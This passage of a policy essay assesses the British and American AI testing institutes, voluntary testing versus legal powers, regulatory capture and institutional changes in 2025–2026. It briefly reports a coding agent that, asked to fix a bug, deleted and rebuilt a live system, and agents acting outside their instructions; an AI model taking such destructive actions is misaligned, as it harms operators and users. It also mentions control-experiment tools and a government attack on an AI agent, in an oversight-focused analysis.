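AISI's record extends beyond its two best-documented projects. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) reports that AISI's roughly 100 staff found major safety gaps in every leading model they tested. Davies, a computer scientist at AISI, says developers try to fix the problems and report back.

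Everyone who tells these stories has a reason to tell them favorably. Developers want customers and governments to trust their products, institutes want budgets and continued access, and ministers want their policy to look successful. The institutes' statements also don't independently confirm the developers' accounts. AISI's September 2025 post referred readers to the companies' posts, and so did NIST's *CAISI Works with OpenAI and Anthropic to Promote Secure AI Innovation* (2025), which cited them as evidence of "concrete security improvements". The episodes probably happened much as the companies describe, since the institutes could have objected and no company would invent an attack that worked half the time on its own product. The larger doubt is about what the companies left out, since they chose which faults to describe and had little reason to publicize any they declined to fix.

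### Tools that anyone can use

AISI also produces work that doesn't require developers' agreement. In 2024 it released Inspect, its testing software, for anyone to use or alter. A tester gives Inspect a set of tasks and connects it to a model. The software can give the model tools, carry on a conversation over many turns, and score the answers, sometimes by having a second model grade them. A university group that could not afford to build such software can use Inspect to repeat someone else's test or write a new one.

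AISI has added to the collection since then. Inspect Evals contains dozens of ready-made tests, the Inspect Sandboxing Toolkit helps researchers test AI agents safely, and ControlArena is a library for experiments on keeping AI systems under control. In 2026, AISI released two tools to make testing more efficient. Transect helps evaluators follow the long record of an agent's work, and optstop saves computing power by ending a test once its results are precise enough.

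A commercial testing firm would have little reason to give these tools to its competitors, so they are a fairly clear case of a public body supplying a public good. AISI's staff can also test open-weight models without asking the developer, because anyone can download them. But a regulator could also publish software and test open-weight models. The tools are therefore a good reason to have technical experts in government, but they do little to show that those experts should work by agreement.

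### Experts first, law later

British ministers present the voluntary arrangement as a first stage. Westminster Brief's *Artificial Intelligence* quotes Narayan telling MPs in May 2026 that the government was building expertise through AISI, developing a wider industry of private testers, and regulating AI at the point of use through each sector's existing watchdogs. According to IBTimes UK's *Britain Signals AI Regulation Could Follow*, he told Reuters later that summer that the government would consider binding rules if voluntary arrangements no longer protected the public. In his October speech he promised to "legislate wherever necessary", but not to rely on law alone.

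His comparison with the factory inspectorate helps to explain the order. The early factory laws had nobody to enforce them. If a government hires the experts first, they can advise on what a later law should require and then enforce it. For a similar reason, the Tony Blair Institute's analysts advised Parliament to leave most technical details, such as test methods and thresholds, to expert bodies that could revise them.

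The weakness is that "later" might mean years. Araujo and colleagues record that the EU began designing its AI law in 2021 and launched the AI Office in early 2024, and developers release several generations of models in three years. A developer could withdraw its cooperation in a day. The promise to legislate would be more convincing if ministers had a bill ready, because a developer that thinks a law is years away has little reason to fear one. AISI's voluntary access to the newest models was already in doubt in September 2026, though The Indian Express' *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says* reports that testing had resumed by mid-October.

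### Public protection or free testing

When an institute finds a fault and the developer fixes it, the public may be safer, but taxpayers may also have paid for work that the developer would otherwise have done itself. CAISI's description of its job leans towards helping industry. NIST wrote in September 2025 that President Trump had tasked it with protecting the private sector from AI security risks, and that it had "assisted American AI developers" for the past year. Developers value the service. OpenAI's *Advancing AI safety through state and federal action* calls for a stronger CAISI and for the federal government to lead the testing of the most advanced systems.

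The weaknesses in ChatGPT Agent mainly threatened OpenAI's own users. OpenAI would lose customers if attackers took over their sessions, so it already had good reason to look for such weaknesses and could pay a security firm to help. A biological weapon would mostly harm people who had never dealt with OpenAI, and the company would bear only a small part of the damage. Developers are therefore likely to spend too little on preventing that kind of harm, and public testing has the most to add there. This makes AISI's work on biological safeguards better evidence of public protection than CAISI's attack, although the attack had the more striking result.

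For some dangers, developers couldn't buy an equivalent test. The British government argued in 2023 that only governments can run evaluations related to national security, because the work requires very sensitive knowledge. An expert with access to secret information about weapons can recognise a dangerous answer that a private tester would think harmless. Microsoft's head of responsible AI, Natasha Crampton, made a similar point in News Ghana's *US Government to Test Google, Microsoft and xAI Models Before Launch*, saying that CAISI's expertise complements the company's own testing. OpenAI reported more than 5,000 hours of other tests on its biological safeguards, but we can't tell from that how much testing it would have done without AISI.

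A fairly simple comparison would show what an institute adds. The developer and the institute could each test the same model for the same number of weeks and send a sealed list of faults to a third party. Suppose that the developer finds 40 faults, the institute finds 15, and 10 are on both lists. Ecologists estimate the size of an animal population from the overlap between two separate catches, and the same method works for faults. The institute found a quarter of the faults on the developer's list, so its own 15 are probably about a quarter of all the faults:

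40 × 15 / 10 = 60

The institute's testing reduces the number of undiscovered faults from 20 to 15, out of an estimated total of 60. The estimate assumes that the institute and the developer search independently. If they use similar methods, or the institute starts from the developer's documents, they will tend to find the same faults, and the true total will be higher than 60. Close cooperation therefore makes the institute's contribution harder to measure, even though it makes testing more productive.

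The sealed lists would also not show whether the developer had cut back its own testing. If it tested less because it expected the institute's help, and would otherwise have found 44 faults, the institute added only one. Detecting this would require records of how much testing developers did before and after they began working with an institute, adjusted for the growing complexity of their models.

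An experiment could get closer to measuring safety itself. A developer could divide its safeguards into ten parts and let AISI test five of them, chosen at random. After the developer fixed the flaws AISI found, a separate team would attack all ten. If the five parts AISI tested held up much better, the testing worked. AISI could then test the other five before launch, so the developer would not have to release weaker safeguards for the sake of the experiment.

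Even this would not measure what happens once people use the model. In *Signals in the Noise*, Bollinger, Aboserie and colleagues (2026) reviewed the research, interviewed 14 experts, and found a significant gap between testing before release and monitoring in use. For example, they report that in December 2025 a coding agent at Amazon's cloud business was asked to fix a routine bug and instead deleted and rebuilt the live system, causing a 13-hour outage. The agent was working as designed, so a test of whether criminals could misuse it would probably not have predicted this. Bollinger and colleagues recommend collecting conversations in which users report bad behaviour, and comparing what AI systems report to their operators with what they do. Records like these could show whether models an institute has tested cause fewer incidents than similar models it has not tested. The comparison would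 have to allow for how many people use each model, since the most capable models probably attract both the most testing and the most users.

Open-weight models limit how long any fix can protect the public. In 2026 AISI found that two of them, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, were about as good at cyber tasks as closed models released four to seven months earlier. People who run a model on their own computers can often remove its safeguards. If the gap is similar for biology, a stronger safeguard on a leading closed model may protect the public for only a few months before somebody can get the same help from an open-weight model.

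## The view that a monitor needs legal powers

AISI and CAISI have helped developers fix faults, but those developers wanted the help. Critics of the voluntary arrangement worry about a developer that does not want to show its model, or that releases it despite the testers' warning. They conclude that a body that needs developers' consent cannot act for the public, because it can protect people only when doing so also serves the developer's interests.

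### The Ada Lovelace Institute's argument

The Ada Lovelace Institute, an independent British body that researches data and AI, argued in a July 2026 report that a monitor needs legal powers. According to MLex's *UK AI model testing leaves regulatory enforcement gap, says top research group* (2026), the report praised AISI's technical capacity but criticised its dependence on companies' cooperation and its lack of any link to regulatory action. AISI can identify a risk, but nobody is responsible for preventing it. The report proposes a dedicated regulator that could compel developers to hand over models for testing, set conditions for public release, and intervene when a model causes harm.

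A right of access would not be enough without the other two powers. If a regulator could only inspect, its only means of stopping a danger it found would be publicity. If it could only set conditions, it would have to take the developer's word that they were met.

The argument goes back at least to the Ada Lovelace Institute's *Safety first?* (2024), an essay written six months after the Bletchley summit. Google, OpenAI, Microsoft and Anthropic had promised the UK access to new models before release, but the essay cited press reports that three of the four main developers had not provided it for their latest ones. Where AISI did get access, it could usually only send the model prompts, without seeing the training data. It also had no assurance that the version it tested was the one people would use. The essay compared this to testing medicines by the drug company's own standards, with no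 regulator able to refuse approval. The Ada Lovelace Institute called for powers to demand models, training data and documents, and to block unsafe releases.

Part of that complaint is now out of date. By 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic were giving testers unprotected models and internal documents, far more access than the essay described. But they did so by choice, so the objection about consent still applies.

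The comparison with medicines also has a weakness, because drug regulators have trials they can trust, whereas AISI wrote in 2024 that no test could yet certify a model as safe. Suppose that 5 in every 100 new models are dangerous, and that the tests flag 80% of the dangerous models and 10% of the safe ones. A regulator that blocked every flagged model would stop 4 dangerous models and about 9.5 safe ones, so 70% of its blocks would be mistakes. Blocking could still be worthwhile. If a mistaken block costs £50 million and a dangerous release costs £1 billion, the blocks prevent £4 billion of harm at a cost of £475 million. But nobody can estimate these harms well, and a regulator with tests this weak would do better to delay flagged models for further testing than to ban them.

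The 2024 essay proposed giving the new powers to AISI itself, alongside existing regulators, while the 2026 report proposes a dedicated regulator. The later proposal partly addresses the objection that testers learn more when they cannot punish developers.

### What a finding is worth to the people who could hide it

In *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (1986), the economist Jean Tirole explained why a supervisor might side with the person she supervises. An owner hires a worker for a job that is sometimes easy and sometimes hard, and only the worker knows which. When it is easy, he can pretend it is hard and save himself effort worth, say, £100. The owner also hires a supervisor, who sometimes finds proof that the job is easy. She cannot forge proof, but she can hide it and claim to have found nothing.

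The worker would pay her up to £100 to hide the proof. The owner therefore has to pay her at least £100 for producing it, or she and the worker will both gain by hiding it. Tirole showed that the owner can do no better than a contract under which hiding the proof is never profitable. But preventing collusion is expensive, and the owner also benefits from asking for less on hard jobs, because that makes it less profitable for the worker to pretend that an easy job is hard.

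With an AI institute, the government is the owner, the institute is the supervisor and the developer is the worker. Suppose a harsh finding would cost the developer £40 million in delayed sales. AISI would not receive £40 million for publishing it, and its staff earn the same salary whether their report is harsh or mild. The developer already supplies access to its next model, which the institute badly wants, and this can influence the institute even if neither side mentions it. The developer therefore doesn't need to offer a bribe, which would be a crime.

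Let V be the value that an institute places on future access, and p the probability that it loses this access by publishing. If B is what the institute gains from publishing, it goes ahead only if

B > p × V

Suppose that losing access would cost an institute £50 million (V), and that publishing a warning carries a 20% chance of losing it (p). Publishing then has an expected cost of £10 million. If the institute would gain £6 million in reputation and influence by publishing, it keeps quiet, even if the warning would be worth £30 million to the public. It would publish only if it thought the chance of losing access was below 12%.

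A perfectly public-spirited institute can also choose silence. It would count the whole £30 million gain from publishing, but also everything the public stands to lose if testing stops. If future tests are worth £200 million to the public, a 20% chance of losing them has an expected cost of £40 million, so silence is the better choice. Appointing more honest staff therefore wouldn't solve the problem, but a legal right of access would. If it cut p, the chance of losing future tests, to 2%, the expected cost would fall to £4 million and the institute would publish.

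A developer can also punish an institute without ending its access. It can send the model a week late, or leave out the internal documents, and call this a scheduling problem. Losing a tenth of the value of access for certain is the same expected loss as a 10% chance of losing it all, and is much harder for outsiders to notice.

Even without legal powers, a monitor may keep its access, because a developer that withdraws it loses useful testing and makes the legislation it wants to avoid more likely. AISI does publish uncomfortable results, including the December finding that two OpenAI models could take over a simulated company network. But a report that a model is alarmingly capable also advertises the model. A better test of AISI's willingness to publish would be a finding that embarrassed a developer without impressing customers, such as a serious fault that the company had declined to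 fix.

### Capture without a bargain

In Tirole's model, the supervisor chooses to hide what she has found. But a public body can also be captured, meaning bent towards the interests of those it watches, without anyone hiding anything. A right of access does not prevent this kind of capture, because staff who share the developers' assumptions may not see a worrying result as worrying, or may never think to run the test that would produce one.

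One route is hiring. Mint's *AI oversight*, an opinion column from September 2026, puts AISI's technical staff at more than 100, drawn from universities, safety organisations and companies including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Many took a pay cut to join, which suggests that they care about the work. But some will presumably want to go back to industry, and a reputation for being difficult may hurt their chances. An institute could avoid the problem by refusing to hire from developers, but there are few other places to look. Hatheway's *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (2026) reports that nearly 70% of new AI PhDs go straight into the private sector and that most researchers who could evaluate the leading models work for the companies that build them. Longer bans on returning to a former employer would help, but they would also discourage good applicants.

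Developers also take part in the debate about what the institutes should be. Supporters of voluntary testing often repeat the Tony Blair Institute's advice that AISI should not become a regulator. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Tony Blair Institute joins forces with leading AI figures at the OII* lists Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark and policy directors at Microsoft and Meta among the people who helped develop the report that gave this advice. Academics wrote much of the report and its argument may be right, but these companies would be among the first to be regulated.

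Money is less of a worry in Britain, where taxpayers fund AISI with about £66 million a year. The Ada Lovelace Institute estimated in 2024 that a proper regulator would cost more than £100 million a year and suggested a levy on the industry, as in finance and medicines. Companies would gain no influence by paying a sum fixed by law, because the risk of capture comes from letting them choose whom to pay.

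Legal powers could make capture worse. In Tirole's model, the more a finding can hurt the worker, the more he will offer the supervisor to hide it. A developer would therefore gain much more from capturing a regulator that can halt a release worth billions than an institute that can only write a report. The economist George Stigler argued in 1971 that industries often seek out regulation and shape it to their own benefit, for instance by keeping out competitors. OpenAI now asks for mandatory safety rules for the largest developers but not for small firms. TechRadar's *Nowhere in the world, including the UK, has a current legislative* points out that a rich company can absorb an expensive testing requirement much more easily. Exempting small firms reduces that worry, though a company approaching the threshold would still face the cost.

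### Auditors and factories in Gujarat

The best evidence on what happens when companies choose their own monitors comes from an experiment in Gujarat, a state in western India. Factories there that are likely to pollute must have a yearly environmental audit. The factory picks and pays the auditor, who reports to the state regulator, which can fine the factory or close it. An auditor who reports too many violations can expect to lose customers.

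In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Esther Duflo, Michael Greenstone, Rohini Pande and Nicholas Ryan described a two-year experiment on 473 factories around the cities of Ahmedabad and Surat. They randomly put about half of the factories under a new system, in which they assigned auditors to factories at random and paid them a fixed fee from a central fund. Other engineers repeated the auditors' measurements at some of the factories. In the second year, auditors whose readings matched the repeat measurements more closely earned more.

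Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories broke the limit on particles in their smoke, but independent measurements put the true figure at 59%. Many of the false readings were just below the legal limit.

Auditors under the new system were about 80% less likely to falsely report a factory as compliant. Some auditors worked under both systems at once and were more truthful under the new one, so the difference came from the incentives rather than the auditors themselves. The factories' emissions also fell by about 0.21 standard deviations, enough to move a median factory to roughly the 42nd percentile, and the dirtiest factories made most of the cuts.

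The experiment changed several things at once, so we can't tell from it whether random assignment, central payment or repeat measurement mattered most. It also took place in a state where a regulator could close a factory. Honest reports would probably have reduced pollution less if factories had been free to ignore them.

AISI falls somewhere between the two systems. Developers don't pay it and can't replace it with a more lenient institute, which is an advantage over Gujarat's old auditors. But developers can decline to deal with it, which gives them a weaker form of the influence that factories had over those auditors.

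The accord that six technology companies signed at the White House in September 2026 looks much more like the old system. Each company promises to have internal controls, a board committee to oversee them, and an outside auditor of its own choosing, but nobody can enforce these promises in court.

Financial auditing shows that letting companies choose their own auditors can work. American companies still hire the firms that check their accounts, but after the energy company Enron collapsed in 2001, Congress moved the choice of auditor from managers to a committee of the board and created a public body to inspect the auditors. The accord copies the board committee but leaves out a public inspector with legal powers, so it has no equivalent of the engineers who repeated the measurements. An AI auditor would also be checking against much vaguer standards than a limit on smoke.

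### What a law cannot make developers do

Supporters of voluntary testing reply that a law can make a developer hand over a model but can't make the developer helpful. Engineers could keep quiet about undocumented strange behaviour, and a company is likely to send a legal demand to its lawyers, who have good reason to hand over only what the law requires.

A later experiment in Gujarat gives this reply some support. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo et al., 2018) reports that when the state regulator inspected a random group of factories much more often, inspectors found more violations but pollution barely fell. The regulator had already been using its judgement to visit the worst polluters, and the extra visits mostly turned up minor breaches that it didn't think worth punishing. Legal powers therefore do most good when the people using them know where to look, and in AI much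 of that knowledge currently comes from cooperative developers.

The reply is weaker as an argument against having any law. A statute could guarantee the institute a minimum, such as access to the finished model for four weeks before release, and leave the institute and the developer free to agree on more. The developer could no longer choose to give nothing, and it would still have reason to cooperate beyond the minimum because it would want help finding faults.

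The power to obtain evidence can also be separate from the power to punish. Britain's Air Accidents Investigation Branch can require an airline to hand over wreckage, records and testimony, but its reports do not assign blame. An AI institute could work the same way, with a separate regulator deciding on penalties. Whether this worked would depend on how much the institute told the regulator. If it reported every fault, developers would treat the two as one body, but if it reported none, Britain would have the gap between finding risks and preventing them that the Ada Lovelace Institute complains of.

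### Leverage without developers

Most of the leading developers are American or Chinese. *Guardrails for growth* (2026), a report by MPs on the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee, accepts that they are outside the UK's jurisdiction. A British law could still require anyone who sells AI in Britain to submit to testing, but a company that dislikes the terms can stop selling there.

Suppose a developer makes £500 million a year in Britain. It would be willing to spend £50 million a year to comply with a testing law. But if the law also required it to hand over the details of how it trains its models, it might see a 2% chance of a leak that would cost it £50 billion. That is an expected loss of £1 billion, so it would leave. The EU's market is roughly five times the size of the UK's, so the same company would make £2.5 billion a year there and would stay. A mid-sized country can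 therefore compel developers to do some things, but probably less than a large bloc can.

A developer's withdrawal from Britain would hurt Britain more than the developer. Smith (2026) notes in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that Britain has no general-purpose AI developer of its own and needs American tools to find weaknesses in software before attackers do. Withdrawal would also leave much of the danger in place, because a criminal abroad can use a model to attack a British hospital whether or not the model is on sale in Britain.

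Another government can also stop a willing developer from complying. In June 2026 the US Commerce Department required Anthropic to obtain licences before letting any foreigner use its two most advanced models. The company couldn't separate foreign from American users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone until Washington lifted the controls on 1 July. In response, researchers at the University of Surrey recommended that countries negotiate guarantees of access with other governments instead of relying on commercial contracts. A British statute would not have helped in June, and it is doubtful that one would have helped in September, when no organisation outside the United States had access to Anthropic's Mythos 5.1.

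### Europe's powers

The EU has the market size that Britain lacks, and since August 2026 its AI Office has been able to enforce the rules on general-purpose models. The Office must first ask for documents. It can evaluate a model only if the documents are not enough or if it wants to investigate a risk to the whole EU. For an evaluation, it can appoint independent experts and ask for the source code. It can also demand changes, up to withdrawing the model from the market.

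The maximum fine for refusing access is 3% of worldwide turnover, or €600 million for a developer with a turnover of €20 billion. Because of this fine, the developer, rather than the monitor, now loses something if the relationship breaks down.

Even so, the AI Office has less power over a release than the Ada Lovelace Institute wants for Britain. European law doesn't require anyone to approve a model before it goes on sale. Developers of the largest models must assess the risks themselves and report serious incidents. They have until August 2027 to comply for models that were on the market before August 2025. Much of the detail is in a voluntary code of practice, which OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed and Meta refused to sign.

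By early December 2026 the enforcement powers were only four months old, too new to have a useful record. The Commission must send a developer its preliminary findings and hear the developer's response before imposing a fine, so we could learn little from an absence of fines this early. It would be more informative to see whether the Office uses its right to evaluate models itself, and whether developers give it the sort of internal material they already give AISI.

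Some evidence suggests that Europe's approach delays access to new models. Smith cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI, a British think tank, which found that developers delayed or withheld 11% of model releases in the EU compared with the United States, and 7% in the UK. She blames regulatory friction. But the UK had no law on advanced models, so the AI Act seems to account for at most the difference of 4 percentage points, and data protection rules may explain some of that.

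### Proposals in Westminster

British ministers used to promise more legislation on AI than they do now. The government agreed that AI needed its own legislation in its reply to a Commons committee, summarised in the Society for Computers & Law's *UK government publishes response to Science, Innovation and Technology Committee report*. It said it would soon consult on binding rules for the most powerful models and would put AISI on a statutory footing. This would not necessarily have given AISI any power over companies, because a statute can simply secure a body's existence, and the government's stated aim was to strengthen AISI's voluntary collaboration with developers. In March 2025 a minister still spoke of an ambition to legislate. When an MP asked that July whether AISI would get statutory powers, the same minister replied that existing regulators were best placed to regulate most AI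 systems at the point of use, as recorded in Parallel Parliament's *AI Security Institute* (2025).

Two parliamentary committees have since pushed the other way. In September 2026 the Joint Committee on Human Rights, made up of MPs and peers, called for a single independent oversight body. ITPro's *Human rights committee calls for new AI safety law* reports that the body would set codes of practice and impose sanctions along the whole AI supply chain, with heavier duties for riskier systems. On 18 November, a report by the Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee identified ten gaps in the UK's safeguards, including the lack of any legal power to gain access to models.

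The business committee's plan gives more detail on dangerous models. The committee wants an AI Safety and Security Bill in the next session of Parliament and a new regulator, separate from AISI. According to the Society for Computers & Law's *House of Commons Select Committee calls for an AI Safety and Security*, the regulator could require independent checks of a developer's safety claims, pause risky training, delay or prohibit a release, and suspend a service already in use. Ministers would decide what risks society should accept, AISI would supply the evidence, and the regulator would enforce the limits. This division of labour answers one of the harder questions about blocking a release, which is who should decide how much risk the public bears. Scientists can estimate a risk but have no special authority to make that decision.

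The government has not gone as far. On 12 October it announced a set of measures against AI risks, and Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute told ITPro that they contained no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on developers. A week later the government tabled an amendment to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes the amendment as a way to understand how AI security incidents happen, with consultation and secondary legislation to follow.

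Accounts of that clause differ a good deal. Smith thinks it would let ministers inspect AI companies anywhere in the world, test their platforms and penalise those that refuse, provided that an essential service such as an energy company relies on their models. Miller, an executive whose company monitors its own AI agents, describes it in *Cyber security* as a power to gather information after somebody has lost control of an agent. Miller writes that when an MP asked the minister for an example of what the clause would cover, the minister said he might have to write to her. Even on Smith's reading, the clause would not give AISI a general right to test models before release. Lord Tarassenko proposed amendments on statutory powers for AISI that would come closer to doing so.

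### Proposals in Washington

The United States has leverage that Britain lacks, because most developers are American companies under American law. A duty to submit models for testing would bind them wherever they sold their products. But Congress has not given CAISI the power to require testing. In 2024 a Senate committee approved the Future of AI Innovation Act, which would have written the American institute into law while leaving its work voluntary. The bill lapsed when that Congress ended.

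Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, went much further with their Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act in September 2025. Their bill would create a testing programme in the Department of Energy, bar developers from releasing advanced models without taking part, and fine violators at least $1 million a day. The minimum fine would be large for a start-up, but perhaps not for the largest developers. A company that expected to earn $10 million a day from a new model could pay it and still profit from the release, so the bill's effect would depend on how far the fines exceeded the minimum.

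In May 2026 the administration was considering a working group of officials and industry executives to plan government reviews of new models. Hatheway argued that companies should not help design their own review, and that a review without consequences is not oversight. The accord signed four months later let the companies choose the auditor.

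## The view that the institutes serve governments more than citizens

AISI and CAISI both belong to the executive branch, so a law that forced developers to cooperate would not make them independent of the government. Since 2023 their governments have renamed both institutes and rewritten their tasks. The British institute has also changed departments, and the American one lost two directors within four months. Some critics point to a series of changes that governments have made to an institute's purpose, leadership or freedom to publish, and conclude that a citizen who relies on an institute is relying on whoever holds office.

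### What left the British remit

The British institute began with a broad purpose. The AI Safety Institute's *About us* page gave its mission as to "minimise surprise to the UK and humanity" from rapid advances in AI. In the institute's founding paper, the UK government described a body working "for the public interest" and named four subjects for its early tests: dangerous uses of a model, its effects on society, the strength of its safeguards, and loss of control. Effects on society included biased answers, discrimination, invasions of privacy and psychological harm. The UK government's *Prime Minister launches new AI Safety Institute* also promised a way to check training data for bias.

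Peter Kyle, then technology secretary, announced the new name at the Munich Security Conference on 14 February 2025. The UK government's *Tackling AI security risks to unleash growth and deliver Plan for Change* set out a new focus on risks "with security implications", such as chemical and biological weapons, cyber-attacks, fraud and child sexual abuse. AISI gained a team to study criminal misuse with the Home Office, and the institute would "not focus on bias or freedom of speech".

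The table sets the two British remits beside the one that the US institute received four months later.

| Subject | UK, November 2023 | UK, February 2025 | US, June 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons and cyber-attacks | Included | Main focus | Main focus |
| Fraud and child sexual abuse | Cyber-crime | Included, with a new team | Not mentioned |
| Bias and discrimination | Included | Ruled out | Not mentioned |
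| Privacy and psychological harm | Included | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Loss of control | Included | Included | Not mentioned |
| International rules | To help lay their foundations | Not mentioned | To resist burdensome ones |

Ministers presented the British change as continuity. Kyle promised in the press release that the institute's work "won't change", and ten days later he told Parliament that the new name better reflected the priorities the team had "always focused on" (Kyle, 2025). That is true of weapons and cyber-attacks, but the 2023 paper had listed effects on society as one of four areas, with no hint that it mattered less. Freedom of speech had never been on the list, so the phrase ruling it out changed nothing in the testing and was probably meant for a political audience.

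Loss of control remained a concern, although many people had expected the word "security" to exclude it. Kyle wrote to Chi Onwurah, chair of the Commons science committee, that the danger might come "from the models themselves" as well as from people misusing them, and that the government could not ignore this.

According to the same letter, Kyle's own department would deal with bias through projects such as the Fairness Innovation Challenge, which supports ways of reducing discrimination by AI. Seventeen months later Burnham abolished the department. The government's summary of where its work went lists online safety and misinformation under the culture department but does not mention bias. A subject removed from an institute's remit may be assigned to a department and then left without one after a reshuffle.

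AISI has kept studying some of AI's effects on society. In December 2025 it found that nearly 10% of UK citizens used chatbots or similar systems for emotional purposes every week. Another of its studies found that models trained for political persuasion became less accurate as they became more convincing. Bias is therefore the only subject that ministers clearly removed, and the reorientation was smaller than the new name suggested.

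### What the American institute gained

The American change is harder to compare line by line because the first US institute had a less detailed founding remit. In 2023 the Center for AI Safety's *National Institutions for AI Safety* described the new national bodies, including the American one, as a way to test for threats from AI and promote safety research and regulation. In June 2025 the US Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick* gave the renamed institute a very different outlook. Lutnick complained that "censorship and regulations" had for too long been justified in the name of national security, and promised that they would no longer limit innovators. The institute had never had the power to censor or regulate anyone, so this promise changed little compared with the new list of tasks.

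CAISI became the industry's "primary point of contact" in the US government for testing and research on commercial AI. It was to concentrate on "demonstrable risks", such as cyber-attacks and biological and chemical weapons. It would also assess the AI systems of America's adversaries, looking for backdoors, track the state of international competition, and represent American interests abroad against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by foreign governments. The statement describing this role refers repeatedly to industry and the private sector, and never to the public.

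People demonstrate a risk by testing for it. If "demonstrable" means that CAISI may study only what somebody has already shown to be dangerous, it will tend to learn about new dangers after they have caused harm. For example, loss of control was missing from the list in 2025, and by 2026 CAISI was helping to write guidance on AI agents that act outside their instructions, after several agents had done so.

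CAISI's duty to resist foreign regulation creates a conflict of interest. Suppose it tests an American model and finds that the model can break into hospital networks. A public warning would help hospitals everywhere, but it would also give the EU's AI Office a reason to demand changes to the model, which is the kind of regulation CAISI is supposed to guard against. CAISI would therefore have a reason to keep quiet even if no developer had influenced it.

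The duty, which AISI was not given, is partly reasonable. Governments commonly send experts to defend their industries in negotiations over technical standards, and an official who has tested the models can explain which foreign rules would cost a lot and achieve nothing. But the government could give that job to people who don't write the test reports.

Britain has a similar problem. On the day Kyle renamed the institute, he also announced a partnership with Anthropic to help the economy grow, though Anthropic is one of the main companies whose models AISI tests. He hoped that a "revitalised" AISI would boost public confidence in AI and so speed up its use. The 2023 paper had already predicted that safer models would bring faster adoption. This hope gives the government a reason to prefer reassuring test results from AISI to alarming ones.

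### Closer to the prime minister

The UK government's *Machinery of Government changes*, published on 22 July 2026, details Burnham's decision to move AISI to the Cabinet Office, the department that coordinates the rest of the government. AISI's page on the government website now describes it as part of that department. The announcement lists the move under a new Office for the Prime Minister and Cabinet, which combines the prime minister's staff with the parts of the Cabinet Office that serve him and the cabinet.

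The new office also contains an AI Taskforce, which is to drive the government's strategy and find opportunities for growth. The Cabinet Office leads efforts to get civil servants to use AI, so if AISI discovered a serious fault in a model that the civil service had just adopted, the warning would go to the department responsible for the adoption. Narayan is minister for AI in both the Cabinet Office and the business department. The old technology department promoted AI too, but AISI now works more closely alongside the people promoting it.

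Closeness to the prime minister also has an advantage. A prime minister who reads AISI's findings himself can act on them across the whole government, while a small unit in a middling department could easily have gone unheard. Burnham's use of AISI's letter in November suggests that the institute has his attention. But when AISI's conclusions support his argument, this closeness will make it harder for citizens to tell whether the scientists persuaded him or adjusted their conclusions to suit him.

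An institute can also lose staff when it is moved. Ian Hogarth, AISI's chair, warned in Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?* that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. AISI is more vulnerable to such losses than most public bodies because it depends on people who could earn more in industry.

### CAISI's directors

In April 2026 the Commerce Department chose Collin Burns, a researcher who had worked at OpenAI and Anthropic, to lead CAISI, then dropped him within days. According to Mitchell (2026), in *Trump Admin Changes Plan to Tap Former Anthropic Researcher*, the department said it had decided to "move in a different direction" while Burns was still going through the hiring process. It picked Chris Fall, an energy official from Trump's first term, instead. MeriTalk, a government technology news service, cites a Washington Post report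 that Burns was dropped because the White House had realised he used to work for Anthropic. At the time Anthropic was in a dispute with the Pentagon, which had called the company a supply chain risk after Anthropic refused to allow unrestricted military use of its models.

By the Post's account, the government objected only to Burns's work for Anthropic, though he had also worked for OpenAI. A government could reasonably bar anyone who has worked for a developer from running the institute, to protect the public from industry capture. But rejecting somebody because his former employer has quarrelled with the government shows CAISI's staff which companies are in favour, and that might affect how they test those companies' models.

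Fall resigned in July, after three months. In Axios' *Scoop*, a Commerce official said the appointment had always been temporary and the department expected to name a successor within weeks. Arvind Raman, the director of CAISI's parent agency, NIST, became CAISI's acting director. He still held both jobs in early November, according to the Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026).

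By then the institute had been renamed again, to the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), though it tests the same models as before. In late September Trump had ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" instead of "Artificial Intelligence" in official communications. TechRadar's *Elon Musk is renaming SpaceXAI to match Trump's new 'Super Intelligence Force'* notes that the order kept the existing legal definition of the technology for the time being.

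### The Super Intelligence Force

On 4 October Trump put Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, in charge of a new Super Intelligence Force to coordinate federal policy on AI. It has 120 days to recommend how the government should address risks such as cyber-attacks and biological weapons, so its term would end around 1 February 2027 unless Trump extends it. The Associated Press' *Trump names national intelligence director Jay Clayton* (2026) names three other members, from the Federal Trade Commission, the Pentagon and the government's personnel office. None of them comes from CAISI or the Commerce Department. The Force reports to the president and his chief of staff.

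Officially, the Force has no authority over CAISI, whose staff answer to Raman and through him to Lutnick. Press reports describe a second line of command, to the White House. CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* relays a report that around April Lutnick invited Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, to help manage CAISI. By October the White House was planning to move three senior CAISI officials there to work under the two men. A White House official attributed the plan to problems coordinating with Commerce. In November two former officials told the Associated Press that CAISI's staff were reporting informally to a White House office.

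Cairncross then lost his job, and Clayton took over as acting national cyber director on 23 November (MeriTalk, *Clayton Tapped as Acting National Cyber Director as Davies Awaits Senate Confirmation*). If the arrangement with Lutnick survived Cairncross's departure, the head of the Force now also helps to run CAISI. Nobody outside the government can easily check whether it did, and this is the main objection to informal command. Without a written chain of command, a congressional committee doesn't know whom to summon after a test goes wrong or a report fails to appear, and Lutnick and the White House can each say that the other was responsible.

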